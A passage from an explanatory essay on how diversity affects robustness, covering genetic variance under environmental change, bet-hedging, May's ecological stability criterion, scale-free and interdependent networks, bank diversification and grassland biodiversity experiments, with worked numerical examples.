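Survival suffers in two ways. Individuals vary around the mean, so many would miss the best value even if the mean were exactly right, and the mean itself lags behind. Taking the logarithm of Bürger and Krall's formula for mean fitness, and assuming a large population and a small g, gives

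Total cost ≈ g/(2V) + k²V/(2g²)

The cost is the drop in the logarithm of average survival, so a cost of 0.05 means about 5% fewer survivors. The table uses V = 20 and k = 0.05.

| Genetic variance g | Lag | Cost of variation | Cost of lag | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.003 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0.113 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 1.26 | 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
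| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.102 |

The two losses are equal at g = 1, but their sum is lowest where g³ = 2k²V², which gives g = 1.26. Bürger and Krall give the same threshold, but their text has the inequality sign the wrong way round.

A population also needs a minimum g to survive. If each individual has two offspring, the population shrinks once fewer than half of them survive. Bürger and Krall's approximation for the fastest tolerable change is g√(2 ln b/V), where b is the number of offspring. With b = 2, a population that faces k = 0.05 needs a g of at least 0.19, so the population in the top row dies out. Kopp and Matuszewski add that such a population usually still has genetic variation when it begins to collapse. It declines because even its best-adapted members are too far behind.

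In this model, some heritable variation is necessary, and more of it helps up to a point, after which it does mild harm. If the best value does not change (k = 0), lag does no harm and any variation is harmful.

Other patterns of change give different answers. After one sudden shift, a population needs variation to reach the new best value before it dwindles away. If conditions swing back every few generations, Bürger and Krall find that it does better to stay where it is and wait. For random fluctuations, they cite a condition that Charlesworth derived in 1993. More genetic variance raises long-run fitness only if

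Variance of the best value / V > 2(1 − c)/(1 + c)

where c is the correlation between one generation's best value and the next. If successive generations are unrelated, the best value must vary by more than 2V before extra genetic variance pays. If c is 0.9, about a tenth of V is enough. Variation thus helps most when the environment moves far and keeps its new state long enough for the offspring of the survivors to benefit. The condition concerns average fitness rather than extinction, however. In simulations with unrelated generations, Bürger found that more genetic variance could slightly prolong survival even when the best value varied by only about V, though a high reproductive rate helped much more.

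The variance g can also change. Bürger and Krall report that steady environmental change raises it in large sexual populations. Kopp and Matuszewski put the increase at up to fourfold in populations with an effective size above 5,000, but find little effect below about 200 to 300. They warn that the extra variance may arrive too late if the environment changes quickly. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation*, a study of fluctuating selection, notes that the size of the increase also depends on the kind of change assumed.

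Bürger and Lynch estimated that populations could keep up with a change of about 10% of a trait's standard deviation per generation, or possibly only 1%. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, tested this with nearly 120,000 simulated populations of 1,000 individuals. They drew heritability, mutation and other settings from ranges found in nature. Only 5.1% of the populations survived for 240,000 generations, and these changed by a median of about 3% of a standard deviation per generation. The survivors also gained about twice as much new variance from mutation as the rest. After adjusting for this, Pagel and colleagues put the sustainable rate at about 2%. Even populations with ordinary heritable variation can therefore die out if their environment changes at a pace that looks slow.

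### Hedging against bad years

When conditions change unpredictably from year to year, selection cannot adapt a population fast enough. Some organisms cope by producing several kinds of offspring, each suited to different conditions, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging. Suppose plants of type A multiply by 4 in wet years and by 0.1 in dry years, while type B does the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally common, and neither can be predicted in spring.

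Type A dies out even though its numbers multiply by an average of 2.05 a year. One wet year and one dry year together multiply them by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is equivalent to multiplying by 0.63 every year, the geometric mean of the two multipliers (the square root of their product). Populations grow by repeated multiplication, so one terrible year can cancel several good ones, and long-run growth depends on the geometric mean.

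Now suppose that half of each generation's seeds are type A and half are type B. In a wet year the A half multiplies by 4 and the B half by 0.1, so the whole population multiplies by 2.05. In a dry year the two rates are swapped, and the population again multiplies by 2.05. If five of the next ten years are wet, 1,000 seeds of type A will leave about 10, but 1,000 seeds of the mixture will leave about 1.3 million. Mixing leaves the ordinary average at 2.05 but removes the swings between years, which raises the geometric mean to the same figure. Asynchrony steadies a community's total in the insurance hypothesis, while in this example it determines whether the population survives.

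The mixture works only if something restores it each generation. If A plants have only A offspring and B plants only B offspring, a field that starts with 500 of each is just as diverse, but each type shrinks separately, and after the same ten years about ten plants remain. A single genotype that always produces both kinds of seed avoids this decline. A genetically uniform population can therefore succeed at bet-hedging where a genetically diverse one may fail.

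The mixture need not be even. If only 5% of seeds are type B, the population still grows by about 6% a year in the long run. A mixture is also not always the best solution. A single type that multiplied by 3 every year would grow faster without any variety. A plant that could detect the coming weather and grow accordingly would do better still, multiplying by 4 every year, compared with 2.05 for the even mixture. That difference is the value of the weather cue, much as Ashby's regulator benefits from information about the disturbance. Kopp and Matuszewski cite theoretical work in which fluctuating conditions favour plasticity when there is a reliable cue, and bet-hedging when there is none.

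Type A could also survive alone if wet and dry conditions varied from field to field in the same year and its seeds scattered widely. About half would land in wet fields each year, so the population would multiply by about 2.05 annually. A population needs to hedge with varied offspring only when all its members face the same weather, they have no warning of it, and no all-weather type does well enough. Where every year is wet, the half-and-half mixture grows about half as fast as type A.

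### Hidden variation and evolvability

Evolutionary biologists also study diversity that has no immediate visible effect. A trait has mutational robustness if most mutations leave it unchanged. Many proteins are quite robust in this way. *Epistasis as a Determinant of the HIV-1 Protease's Robustness to Mutation* cites experiments in which 84% of single mutants of one viral enzyme still worked, as did 65% of mutants of a bacterial protein that switches genes off. This robustness appears to conflict with evolvability, the ability to produce useful new heritable variation, because selection cannot act on mutations that change nothing.

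In *Robustness and evolvability* (2007), Andreas Wagner examined this conflict using RNA, a molecule whose sequence of chemical letters (the genotype) determines the shape it folds into (the phenotype). According to the Santa Fe Institute's *External Professor Wagner resolves robustness and evolvability paradox*, he found that a robust sequence gives access to fewer new shapes, because more of its mutations leave its shape unchanged. But he found that a robust shape, one that tends to survive mutation across the many sequences that produce it, makes new shapes easier to reach.

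*The role of robustness in phenotypic adaptation and innovation* (Wagner, 2012) explains this through genotype networks, which are large connected sets of genotypes with the same phenotype. A population can spread through such a network one mutation at a time without changing its phenotype. Its members then differ in which new phenotypes they can reach with one more mutation.

Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, asked when robustness helps a population adapt. In their model, a mutation is neutral with probability q, and each genotype can reach only a limited set of other phenotypes. They found that robustness can help or hinder adaptation, depending on population size, mutation rate and how many phenotypes are within reach. It can help if one mutation gives an individual access to only some of the possible phenotypes.

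Suppose, for example, that there are 100 possible new phenotypes, and each genotype can reach 5 of them by one mutation. The environment changes so that only one of the 100 will survive. If the whole population shares one genotype, the chance that it can reach the right phenotype is 5%. If the population has spread across 30 genotypes, each with its own random set of 5, the chance that at least one of them can reach it is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If every genotype could reach all 100 phenotypes, spreading out would gain nothing, and robustness would only make useful mutations rarer. Robustness must also be incomplete, because if q were 1, no mutation would produce a new phenotype.

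Bornberg-Bauer and Kramer (2010), in *Robustness versus evolvability*, praise the model for avoiding complications that had troubled earlier simulations of molecules. But it does not follow that evolution made organisms robust so that they could adapt later, an idea that *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* calls highly contested. Robustness may simply be a by-product of how protein networks are built, since most proteins in them have few connections and losing one may do little damage.

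The members of such a population all do the same thing, so it has no functional diversity in the trait, but it can still be well prepared for change. Its hidden differences don't help it withstand the initial shock, but they improve its chance of recovering afterwards if it survives long enough for the right mutation to appear and spread.

### Diverse groups of problem solvers

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about teams in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In the theorem, a problem has a finite number of possible solutions, one of which is best, and all the solvers agree on how good each solution is. A solver starts from a given solution, moves to one at least as good, and then gets stuck. In a group, another solver continues from there, until no member can improve on the solution.

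Hong and Page also assume that no solver finds the best solution from every starting point, that wherever the group stops short of the best solution, some type of solver could move on, and that exactly one type has the highest average score. They draw a large pool of solvers at random, in which the same type can appear many times. They prove that, for suitable sizes of pool and group, a randomly chosen group will beat a group of the best individuals in the pool.

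In a simple example, a problem has four solutions worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Solver A goes straight to 4 from 1 or 2 but gets stuck at 3. Solver B gets stuck at 1 and 2 but can go from 3 to 4. If every starting point is equally likely, A averages 3.75 points and B averages 2.75. Ten copies of A still average 3.75, because they all get stuck in the same place. A and B together always reach 4. In a large enough pool, the ten best individuals will all be copies of A, while a large random group will almost certainly contain both types.

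The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). One of her objections was technical and is easily met by adding the assumption that no two solutions are equally good. Without it, solvers could pass the problem back and forth between two equal solutions without making progress. Her more serious objection was that the theorem is close to trivial. It compares many copies of one solver with a group that contains that solver and every other type, so the diverse group can hardly do worse. A real committee of the ten ablest candidates would not consist of ten identical people, and the theorem does not show that such a committee would do worse than a randomly chosen one.

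Defenders of the result can cite Hong and Page's computer simulations, in which the best solvers were similar but not identical. Each solver searched a ring of randomly valued solutions by checking a few fixed distances ahead. Groups of ten randomly chosen solvers beat groups of the ten best by about two points out of 100. Thompson argued that the random selection, not the diversity, explained this success. Singer (2019) replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* that the random groups did better because their solvers used different methods, and that drawing at random was only one way to get that difference.

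Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the simulation result depends on the kind of problem. On Hong and Page's ring, the value of one solution is unrelated to the values of its neighbours. When neighbouring solutions have more similar values, groups of the best solvers can do better than random groups. Thompson's criticism greatly weakens the theorem as a guide to choosing a team, but the simulations still show that diversity can beat ability on some problems.

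In both the theorem and the simulations, the solvers must get stuck in different places. The group must also be able to recognise a better solution when one member finds it, which makes it an any-part system, like the mine that floods only if every pump fails. A group that decided by majority vote might reject B's improvement. The theorem concerns how well a group performs on a fixed problem, not how robust it is, since it involves no disturbance, loss of members or change in the problem.

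## When diversity destabilises: models of interacting species and connected networks

In the models of averaging and backup, adding a part rarely disturbs the others, but species in a real food web eat, shade and pollinate one another, so a shock to one can spread to the rest. Until about 1970 most ecologists thought that these connections made communities steadier. Robert MacArthur argued in the 1950s that a predator with many kinds of prey suffers less when one of them becomes scarce. Charles Elton pointed out that pests break out more often in simple communities, such as crop fields and small islands, than in rich ones. *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* (Loreau, 2010) describes how mathematical work in the early 1970s replaced this view with almost the opposite one, that diversity and complexity cause instability.

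Part of that work came from W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety is usually cited in favour of diversity. In 1970 he and Mark Gardner used a computer to study systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables connected at random. Most were stable until the share of connected pairs passed a critical level, then abruptly became unstable. Two years later Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, worked out mathematically what happens in large systems.

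### Local stability

May asked whether a community is locally stable. A community is at equilibrium when all its populations are constant, and it is locally stable if it always returns to the same equilibrium after a small disturbance adds or removes a few individuals.

With two species, the calculation is short. Let x and y be the distances of the two populations from their equilibrium values. Each species limits its own growth at rate d, for example because crowded plants shade their own seedlings. The effect of the second species on the first is a, and the effect of the first on the second is b:

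Rate of change of x = −d·x + a·y

Rate of change of y = b·x − d·y

The solutions combine terms that grow or shrink as e^(λt), where t is time and λ is one of the system's two eigenvalues, −d + √(ab) and −d − √(ab). A disturbance dies away only if both eigenvalues are negative or, if they are complex numbers, have negative real parts.

In these examples, d = 1. If two competitors each affect the other with strength −0.5, the eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, and the pair returns to equilibrium. If the strength is −1.2, the eigenvalues are 0.2 and −2.2, so part of any disturbance grows. Two mutualists, which help each other, have the same eigenvalues as competitors with effects of the same size, because the product ab is the same. But if a is 1.2 and b is −1.2, as for a predator and its prey, the square root of ab is imaginary and the real part of both eigenvalues stays at −1. The two populations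 swing up and down, but the swings die away as fast as a disturbance to either species alone.

### May's criterion

May considered S species. Each species affects each other species with probability C, the connectance, and otherwise has no direct effect on it. He drew the effects at random from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, the interaction strength. When S is large, such a community is almost certainly stable if

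s√(SC) < d

and almost certainly unstable if s√(SC) is greater than d.

The square root arises, as it does in averaging, because random effects partly cancel. Each species receives about SC effects from others, with random signs. Their variances add up to SC·s², so their combined effect has a typical size of s√(SC), and self-limitation must outweigh it. This is only a rough explanation. In the full proof, as Jacquet (2016) explains, the eigenvalues fill a circle centred on −d with radius s√(SC), and the community is stable if no part of the circle reaches zero. Stronger self-limitation moves the circle away from zero, and lower complexity shrinks it.

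Suppose s = 0.3, C = 0.1 and d = 1. With 100 species, s√(SC) is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, so the community is stable. With 200 species it is 0.3 × √20, or 1.34, so the community is unstable. The largest stable community has 111 species.

In this example, the new species are as strongly and widely connected as the old ones. If s fell to 0.2 as the community grew, 200 species would give 0.89 and be stable. If each species interacted with about ten others regardless of the community's size, SC would stay at 10, and by May's formula stability would not depend on the number of species. May noted that species with many partners should interact with them weakly. He also suggested that communities would be more likely to be stable if their interactions formed separate blocks. In Gardner and Ashby's models, communities of 12 species with a connectance of 15% were almost never stable, but 35% were stable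 if the same number of interactions was confined to three isolated groups of four species.

May's theorem refutes the idea that complexity alone must stabilise a community. It still allows complex communities such as rainforests to persist, as they evidently do. May concluded that ecologists should look for the "devious strategies" that keep natural systems stable (quoted in Dougoud, 2018).

### Food webs that are not random

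An obvious candidate is that real species do not affect each other at random. Foxes benefit from rabbits and rabbits suffer from foxes, whereas in May's model the signs of the two effects are unrelated. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, studied the case where the effects are related and derived a separate stability criterion for each type of interaction. The table shows these criteria for normally distributed interaction strengths, and its last column applies each formula to the example above.

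| Type of interaction | Stable if | Largest S when s = 0.3, C = 0.1, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | s√(SC) < πd/(π − 2), or about 2.75d | 841 |
| Random (May) | s√(SC) < d | 111 |
| Competition | s[√(SC)·(π + 2 − 4C)/√(π(π − 2C)) + C√(2/π)] < d | 43 |
| Mutualism | s(S − 1)C√(2/π) < d | 42 |
| Even mix of competition and mutualism | s√(SC) < πd/(π + 2), or about 0.61d | 41 |

Allesina and Tang checked the formulas by simulating 1,000 communities for each of many settings. With s = 0.25 and the same C and d, the simulated limits were within about 5% of the predicted ones for every type except mutualism. Half the mutualistic communities were unstable above 41 species, rather than the predicted 51, so the 42 in the table is probably too high as well.

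The random, predator–prey and mixed communities can contain exactly the same interaction strengths and differ only in how those strengths are paired. When prey increase, predators increase too and push the prey back down, which counteracts the disturbance. When one competitor increases, the other declines and competes less with the first, which amplifies the disturbance. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2023) gives a stability condition that covers all three cases, s√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects in a pair. May's random case has ρ = 0. With normally distributed strengths, ρ is −0.64 for predators and prey and 0.64 for the mix of competition and mutualism.

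The limit on the number of species disappears as ρ approaches −1, the value it takes when each predator harms its prey exactly as much as the prey benefits the predator. Allesina and Tang conclude that a predator–prey web can be stable at any size if its pairs are coupled tightly enough. They also found, contrary to the usual view, that many weak interactions and a few strong ones destabilise such a web when s is held fixed, because the effects within each pair are then less closely matched. The same pattern stabilises a community of mutualists or competitors.

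But replacing random webs with more realistic ones can lower the limit. Allesina and Tang tried two standard models of who eats whom. In the cascade model, each species can eat only those ranked below it. In the niche model, each species eats everything within a certain range of the ranking. With s = 0.25, the simulated limit was 1,201 species for predator–prey webs with no further structure, 1,134 for the cascade model and only 461 for the niche model. Plants and pollinators often form nested networks, in which the partners of a specialist are a subset of the partners of a generalist. Nesting lowered the limit for mutualists from 41 species to 28, although many ecologists had expected it to be stabilising. Natural food webs persist with both this kind of structure and many weak interactions. Allesina and Tang suggest that the two may be stabilising together even though each is destabilising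 alone, for instance if predators with many kinds of prey affect each kind only weakly.

Chen and colleagues review several other features of real communities:

- Movement between many separate local communities raises the limit, in effect adding the rate of movement to d.
- Delays between a change in one species and its effect on another usually make a community less stable.
- Dividing the web into modules helps moderately if the modules are of similar size and the average interaction is negative.
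- When a few species have far more partners than the rest, random webs become less stable, though a moderate inequality can stabilise predator–prey webs.

They also report that models of food webs recorded in nature are stable only if most species strongly limit their own growth. The strength of this self-limitation, d, therefore matters as much as the arrangement of the interactions. May assumed that d was the same for every species.

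### Species that change partners

All these criteria treat the interactions as fixed, but a bee can switch to another flower when its usual one is scarce. *Stability of an adaptive hybrid community* (Mougi, 2016) simulated communities in which half the species were resources, such as plants, and half were consumers. Each consumer either exploited its resources, as a herbivore does, or helped them, as a pollinator does. In some runs, consumers could shift their effort towards the partners that gave them the fastest growth. Mougi ran each setting 1,000 times and measured the share of species that survived, which is a different test from local stability.

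When the consumers were all exploiters or all mutualists, switching reduced survival, especially in large and highly connected communities. In communities with both kinds, switching increased survival, most of all at an intermediate mix. Larger or more connected communities then kept a higher share of their species. Without switching, mixing the two kinds made little difference. Mougi's explanation is that pollinators favour plants that are already common, which would normally drive rarer plants out. Herbivores that can switch soon move to those common plants and hold them back. The pollinators then move to other plants, which recover.

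This model reverses May's relationship between complexity and stability, but only with both adaptive behaviour and a mixture of interactions. In earlier models, switching by predators was enough on its own. Mougi attributes the disagreement partly to the lack of top predators in the new model, so the effect of switching depends on details of the food web that the theory does not specify.

### Steady totals and unsteady populations

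May's result seems to contradict the portfolio effect and the insurance hypothesis, in which more species make total biomass steadier. But May studied whether each population returns to its equilibrium, and a total can be steady when its parts are not. The two strong competitors above show how. With d = 1 and effects of −1.2, adding the two equations gives

Rate of change of (x + y) = −2.2(x + y)

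and subtracting them gives

Rate of change of (x − y) = 0.2(x − y)

Suppose each species has 1,000 plants at equilibrium, and a disturbance adds 10 plants to the first. The total returns to 2,000 almost at once, but the gap between the species keeps growing. After ten units of time, the first species has about 1,037 plants and the second about 963. May would classify this meadow as unstable, although a farmer who weighed the hay would see no change. The equations hold only near equilibrium, so they can't predict the final outcome. But if one species eventually drives out the other, the farmer will lose a species that might have served as a backup.

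For two mutualists with effects of 1.2, the gap between them closes instead, but the total drifts away from its equilibrium. A community that is unstable by May's criterion can therefore have a steady total, but does not always.

Loreau also points out that May's theory assumes a constant environment with a single small disturbance, while the portfolio effect and the insurance hypothesis are about environments that never stop fluctuating. Loreau cites a food-web model that produces both MacArthur's result, that diverse prey buffer a predator, and May's, that diversity makes populations fluctuate more. The model sometimes produces both results under the same conditions.

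### Networks with hubs

Physicists have studied networks simpler than food webs, in which nodes such as airports or computers either work or fail, to find out whether the nodes that still work can reach one another. The diversity in these models is variation in the number of links per node, which falls under what Page calls configuration.

Suppose a country has eleven airports. In one design, ten small airports each have flights only to a central hub. In the other, the eleven form a ring, and each has flights to its two neighbours. If storms close three airports at random, the hub stays open 73% of the time, and passengers can then travel between all eight open airports. In the ring, the eight open airports stay connected only if the three closed ones are next to each other, which happens 7% of the time. But a saboteur can stop all flights in the hub design by closing the hub, whereas closing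 any single airport in the ring leaves the other ten connected.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, tested this contrast on a larger scale. They built two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, they placed the links at random, so most nodes had close to the average of four. They grew the second one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have a great many. They then removed nodes from each network, either at random or starting with the most connected. After each step, they measured the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes and the size of the largest group of nodes still connected to each other.

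Removing 5% of the nodes at random did not lengthen the average path in the scale-free network, because most of the lost nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average path length, and removing about 18% broke the network into small fragments. In the random network, the order of removal made little difference. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* reports a similar result for a measure of how easily nodes can reach each other. An intact scale-free network scored 0.24, compared with 0.15 for an intact random one, but removing the 2% of nodes with the most links cut the scale-free network's score to 0.12.

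Albert and colleagues repeated the test on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes had no effect on the average path length, but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. Removing about 3% of the nodes, starting with the most connected, broke the network into disconnected pieces. For a sample of 325,729 web pages, the corresponding figure was 6.7%.

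Albert and colleagues report that the random network falls apart after losing 28% of its nodes at random, but this figure is doubtful. According to *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), a single random network holds together as long as its nodes average more than one link each. A network that starts with an average of four links per node should therefore survive the random loss of up to 75% of its nodes. Hubs still improve a network's tolerance of random loss, but networks without them are tougher than Albert and colleagues suggest. The fragility of scale-free networks to the removal of their hubs does not depend on the 28% figure.

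### Networks that depend on each other

The advantage of hubs under random loss can also disappear when two networks depend on each other. For example, power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity, so a failure in either network can spread to the other and back.

Suppose there are six power stations and six computers, numbered 1 to 6. Each station needs the computer with its own number, and the reverse. Power lines connect the stations in the order 1–2–3–4–5–6, and data cables connect the computers in the order 3–6–5–1–4–2. Anything cut off from the largest connected group in its own network stops working. If station 2 fails, the following happens:

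1. Station 1 is cut off from stations 3 to 6, so it stops too. Computers 1 and 2 lose power.
2. Without computer 1, computer 4 is cut off from 3, 6 and 5. It stops, and so does station 4.
3. Without station 4, station 3 is cut off from 5 and 6. It stops, and so does computer 3.

Stations 5 and 6 and their computers are still connected, so the cascade ends with a third of the system working. If the stations had not needed computers, losing station 2 would have left four of the six stations working.

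Buldyrev and colleagues analysed the same process in very large networks. They paired each node in one network with a randomly chosen node in the other, removed a fraction of the pairs at random, and followed the cascade until it stopped. For two random networks with an average of k links per node, a large part of the system keeps working only if at least 2.4554/k of the nodes survive the initial loss. For a single random network, the threshold is 1/k. With an average of four links per node, the pair therefore collapses after losing 39% of its nodes, while a single network collapses after losing 75%.

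The collapse is also more sudden. As nodes disappear from a single random network, its working part shrinks gradually to nothing. In the paired networks with four links per node, 31% of the nodes still work just before the threshold, and almost none just after it. An operator who judged the system's safety by the share of nodes still working would get little warning.

Buldyrev and colleagues then compared networks that all averaged four links per node but distributed those links more or less unequally. In one, every node had four links. Another was random, and three were scale-free, with increasingly dominant hubs. The more unequal the distribution, the smaller the random loss of nodes that destroyed the pair of networks. They give two reasons. First, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it stops working when that node is cut off. Second, for a fixed average,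 large hubs leave more nodes with only one or two links, and these are the easiest to cut off.

Each node in this model needs both a connection in its own network and a working partner in the other, so it is a small every-part system, like the car factory with five suppliers. The result assumes that this dependence is strict and that nodes are paired at random. If hubs in one network depended only on hubs in the other, the first reason would no longer apply. If a power station had a backup computer or could run for a while without one, fewer failures would spread.

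### Banks that diversify in the same way

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May argued in 2011 that when all banks hold similar assets, each bank may have a low risk of failing while the whole system has a high risk of collapsing. Nicholas Beale, May and colleagues analysed this conflict between individual and systemic risk in more detail the same year.

Suppose there are two banks, each with 100 to invest, and two assets, X and Y. Each year, each asset independently has an 8% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 80%. Otherwise it holds its value. A bank fails if it loses more than 35.

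| Holdings | Each bank fails | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 all X, bank 2 all Y | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Both half X, half Y | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Both three quarters X | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Bank 1 three quarters X, bank 2 three quarters Y | 2.8% | 1% | 4.6% |

In the first row, each bank holds one asset and fails whenever that asset loses value. If both banks split their money evenly between the two assets, each survives a 40% fall in one of them, because it loses only 20% of its money. It fails only if one asset loses 80% or both lose 40%. This cuts each bank's risk of failure by more than half, but the banks now hold the same assets, so they always fail together. The chance that both fail rises from 1% to 4.6%.

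The even split is worse for the economy only if a double failure costs more than five times as much as a single one. In the first row, there is an 18% chance that exactly one bank fails and a 1% chance that both do. In the second, there is a 4.6% chance that both fail. So large a difference in cost is plausible for large banks, because a healthy bank can take over a failed bank's customers, but a double failure may leave no healthy bank to do so. For two small banks in a large economy, the even split would probably be better.

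In the last two rows, each bank puts three quarters of its money in one asset and the rest in the other. Its chance of failing is 2.8%, lower than with an even split, because it can now survive even an 80% fall in its smaller holding. If the two banks favour different assets, they both fail only 1% of the time, as in the first row. But each bank's own risk is 2.8% whichever asset it favours, so neither has a reason to differ, and if X pays slightly better, both will favour X.

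Beale and colleagues found in their models that the expected cost of multiple bank failures depends largely on how much risk the banks take and how different their holdings are. They suggested that regulators could reward banks for diversifying in different ways from one another, which might make the system safer without requiring every bank to hold more capital. The example above leaves out loans between banks and the fall in prices when failing banks sell their assets. Either could let one bank's failure cause another's, even if their holdings are different.

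Whether more diversity will protect a system of connected parts therefore depends on how strongly the parts affect each other, and whether those effects counteract a disturbance or amplify it. It also depends on whether the diversity lies within each part or between the parts, and whether failures hit parts at random or the most connected parts first.

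## Experiments that vary the number of species

Ecologists have tested these theories by building communities that differ in their number of species. They sow plots or fill flasks with one species, two, four and so on, then follow each community through years of ordinary weather or through a disturbance. In the best designs, they choose both the number of species in each plot and the species themselves at random, so plots with sixteen species are no more likely to have good soil than plots with one.

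### Drought and fertiliser at Cedar Creek

The most influential early study, Tilman and Downing's *Biodiversity and stability in grasslands* (1994), used 11 years of records from grassland plots at Cedar Creek, a research site in Minnesota, rather than setting the number of species directly. In 1987 and 1988 the site had its worst drought in 50 years. Plots that had more species before the drought kept more of their productivity during it and recovered more fully afterwards.

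Because the relationship was curved, Tilman and Downing concluded that each further species lost would weaken drought resistance more than the last. They took this as evidence against the view that most species are redundant. But the curve also means that losing one species from a species-rich plot made little difference, which is close to what the redundancy view predicts.

The more serious problem was that researchers had given the plots different amounts of nitrogen fertiliser, which lets a few tall plants shade out the rest. The species-poor plots therefore tended to be the fertilised ones, and lush, fertilised plants may suffer more in a drought however many species grow around them. Huston (1997), in *Hidden treatments in ecological experiments*, re-examined three types of biodiversity experiment and argued that "hidden treatments" of this kind, not diversity, had caused the reported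 gains in productivity, nutrient use and stability.

A randomised experiment avoids the fertiliser problem, and the Cedar Creek researchers had already begun one. Tilman, Reich and Knops describe it in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (2006). They sowed 168 plots, each 9 metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species of perennial plants. They drew each plot's species at random from a pool of 18, gave every plot the same total weight of seed, and weeded out other species three or four times a year. Every August from 1996 to 2005 they clipped, dried and weighed strips of vegetation from each plot. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over that decade.

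The temporal stability of total biomass was about 70% higher in the plots with 16 species than in those with one. Tilman and colleagues calculated this after removing the upward trend in the richer plots, which would otherwise have counted as instability. The effect of species number on stability was stronger in the second five years than in the first.

### Steadier totals, less steady species

Individual species showed the opposite pattern, with each one's biomass varying more relative to its mean in plots that had more species. Tilman's 1996 analysis of the fertilised plots had shown the same pattern, according to the summary in the University of Maryland's *Diversity and Stability*.

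The two results are compatible, just as a community that is unstable by May's criterion can still have a steady total. Suppose a plot with one species has a mean yield of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, so its temporal stability is 3.3. Another plot has four species that fluctuate independently, each with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.5. Each species has a stability of only 2, but their total has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, so its stability is 4. The second plot is better for producing a steady supply of hay, but it might not be better for conserving a particular flower.

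Tilman and colleagues tested three explanations for the steadier totals. The first was that competing species offset each other more in richer plots. In that case, the summed covariances between species should have fallen as the number of species rose, but they did not. The second was the portfolio effect, which occurs only if variance rises with the mean to a power above 1. At Cedar Creek the power was 1.6. The third was that richer plots grow more, which raises the mean relative to the fluctuations. From 2001 to 2005, plots with 16 species had on average 180% more biomass than plots with one.

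With a power of 1.6, sixteen independent species with equal shares of a fixed total would be about 2.3 times as steady as one species (16^0.3). The real plots were only 1.7 times as steady, even though their extra growth helped steady them, presumably because a few species supplied most of the biomass and all the species had the same weather.

### Many species or one strong one?

Random assignment answers the objection about fertiliser, but not a second one Huston raised, which is that a plot with more species is more likely to contain any particular one. With a pool of 18, a given species grows in about 6% of the plots with one species and 89% of the plots with sixteen. If that species is very productive and takes over wherever it grows, the plots with more species will produce more on average even if no species benefits from the others. Ecologists call this a sampling effect, and drawing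 species at random produces it.

To separate the two, Michel Loreau and Andy Hector proposed in 2001 that researchers compare each species' yield in a mixture with its yield alone. The first divided by the second is the species' relative yield. Wagg, Roscher and colleagues (2022), in *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment*, give the formulas:

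Complementarity effect = (sum of the relative yields − 1) × average yield alone

Selection effect = total yield of the mixture − average yield alone − complementarity effect

(They calculate the selection effect from a covariance, which gives the same number.) Suppose species A yields 200 alone and species B yields 100, an average of 150. The table shows three possible results of sowing a plot with half its seed from each species.

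| What happens in the mixture | Yield of A | Yield of B | Total | Complementarity | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes over | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | +50 |
| Each yields three quarters of what it yields alone | 150 | 75 | 225 | +75 | 0 |
| B nearly takes over | 20 | 90 | 110 | 0 | −40 |

The first row is Huston's case. In the second, each species competes less with the other than with its own kind, perhaps because their roots reach different depths, and the mixture yields more than either species could alone. In the third, the less productive species outcompetes the other, so the selection effect is negative.

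Most of the evidence from grasslands fits the second row better than the first. *Diversity and Productivity in a Long-Term Grassland Experiment* (Tilman, Reich and colleagues, 2001) found that many of the plots with more species in the randomised Cedar Creek experiment outgrew even the best monoculture. A sampling effect alone cannot produce that, because a plot taken over by the best species can at most match that species growing alone. In the Jena Experiment, a large German study, Wagg and colleagues found that the complementarity effect rose with the number of species while the selection effect fell.

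BIODEPTH, an experiment at eight European sites, gave results very similar to Cedar Creek's, according to Loreau. Critics suspected that legumes, which take nitrogen from the air, explained these results. Hector (2007), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem functioning*, accepted that legumes were important there but showed that the patterns did not generally fit a sampling effect for legumes. *Plant diversity effects on grassland productivity are robust to both nutrient enrichment* pools 16 experiments that varied both the number of species and the supply of nutrients or water. Neither nutrients nor drought changed the link between diversity and productivity, which came largely from complementarity.

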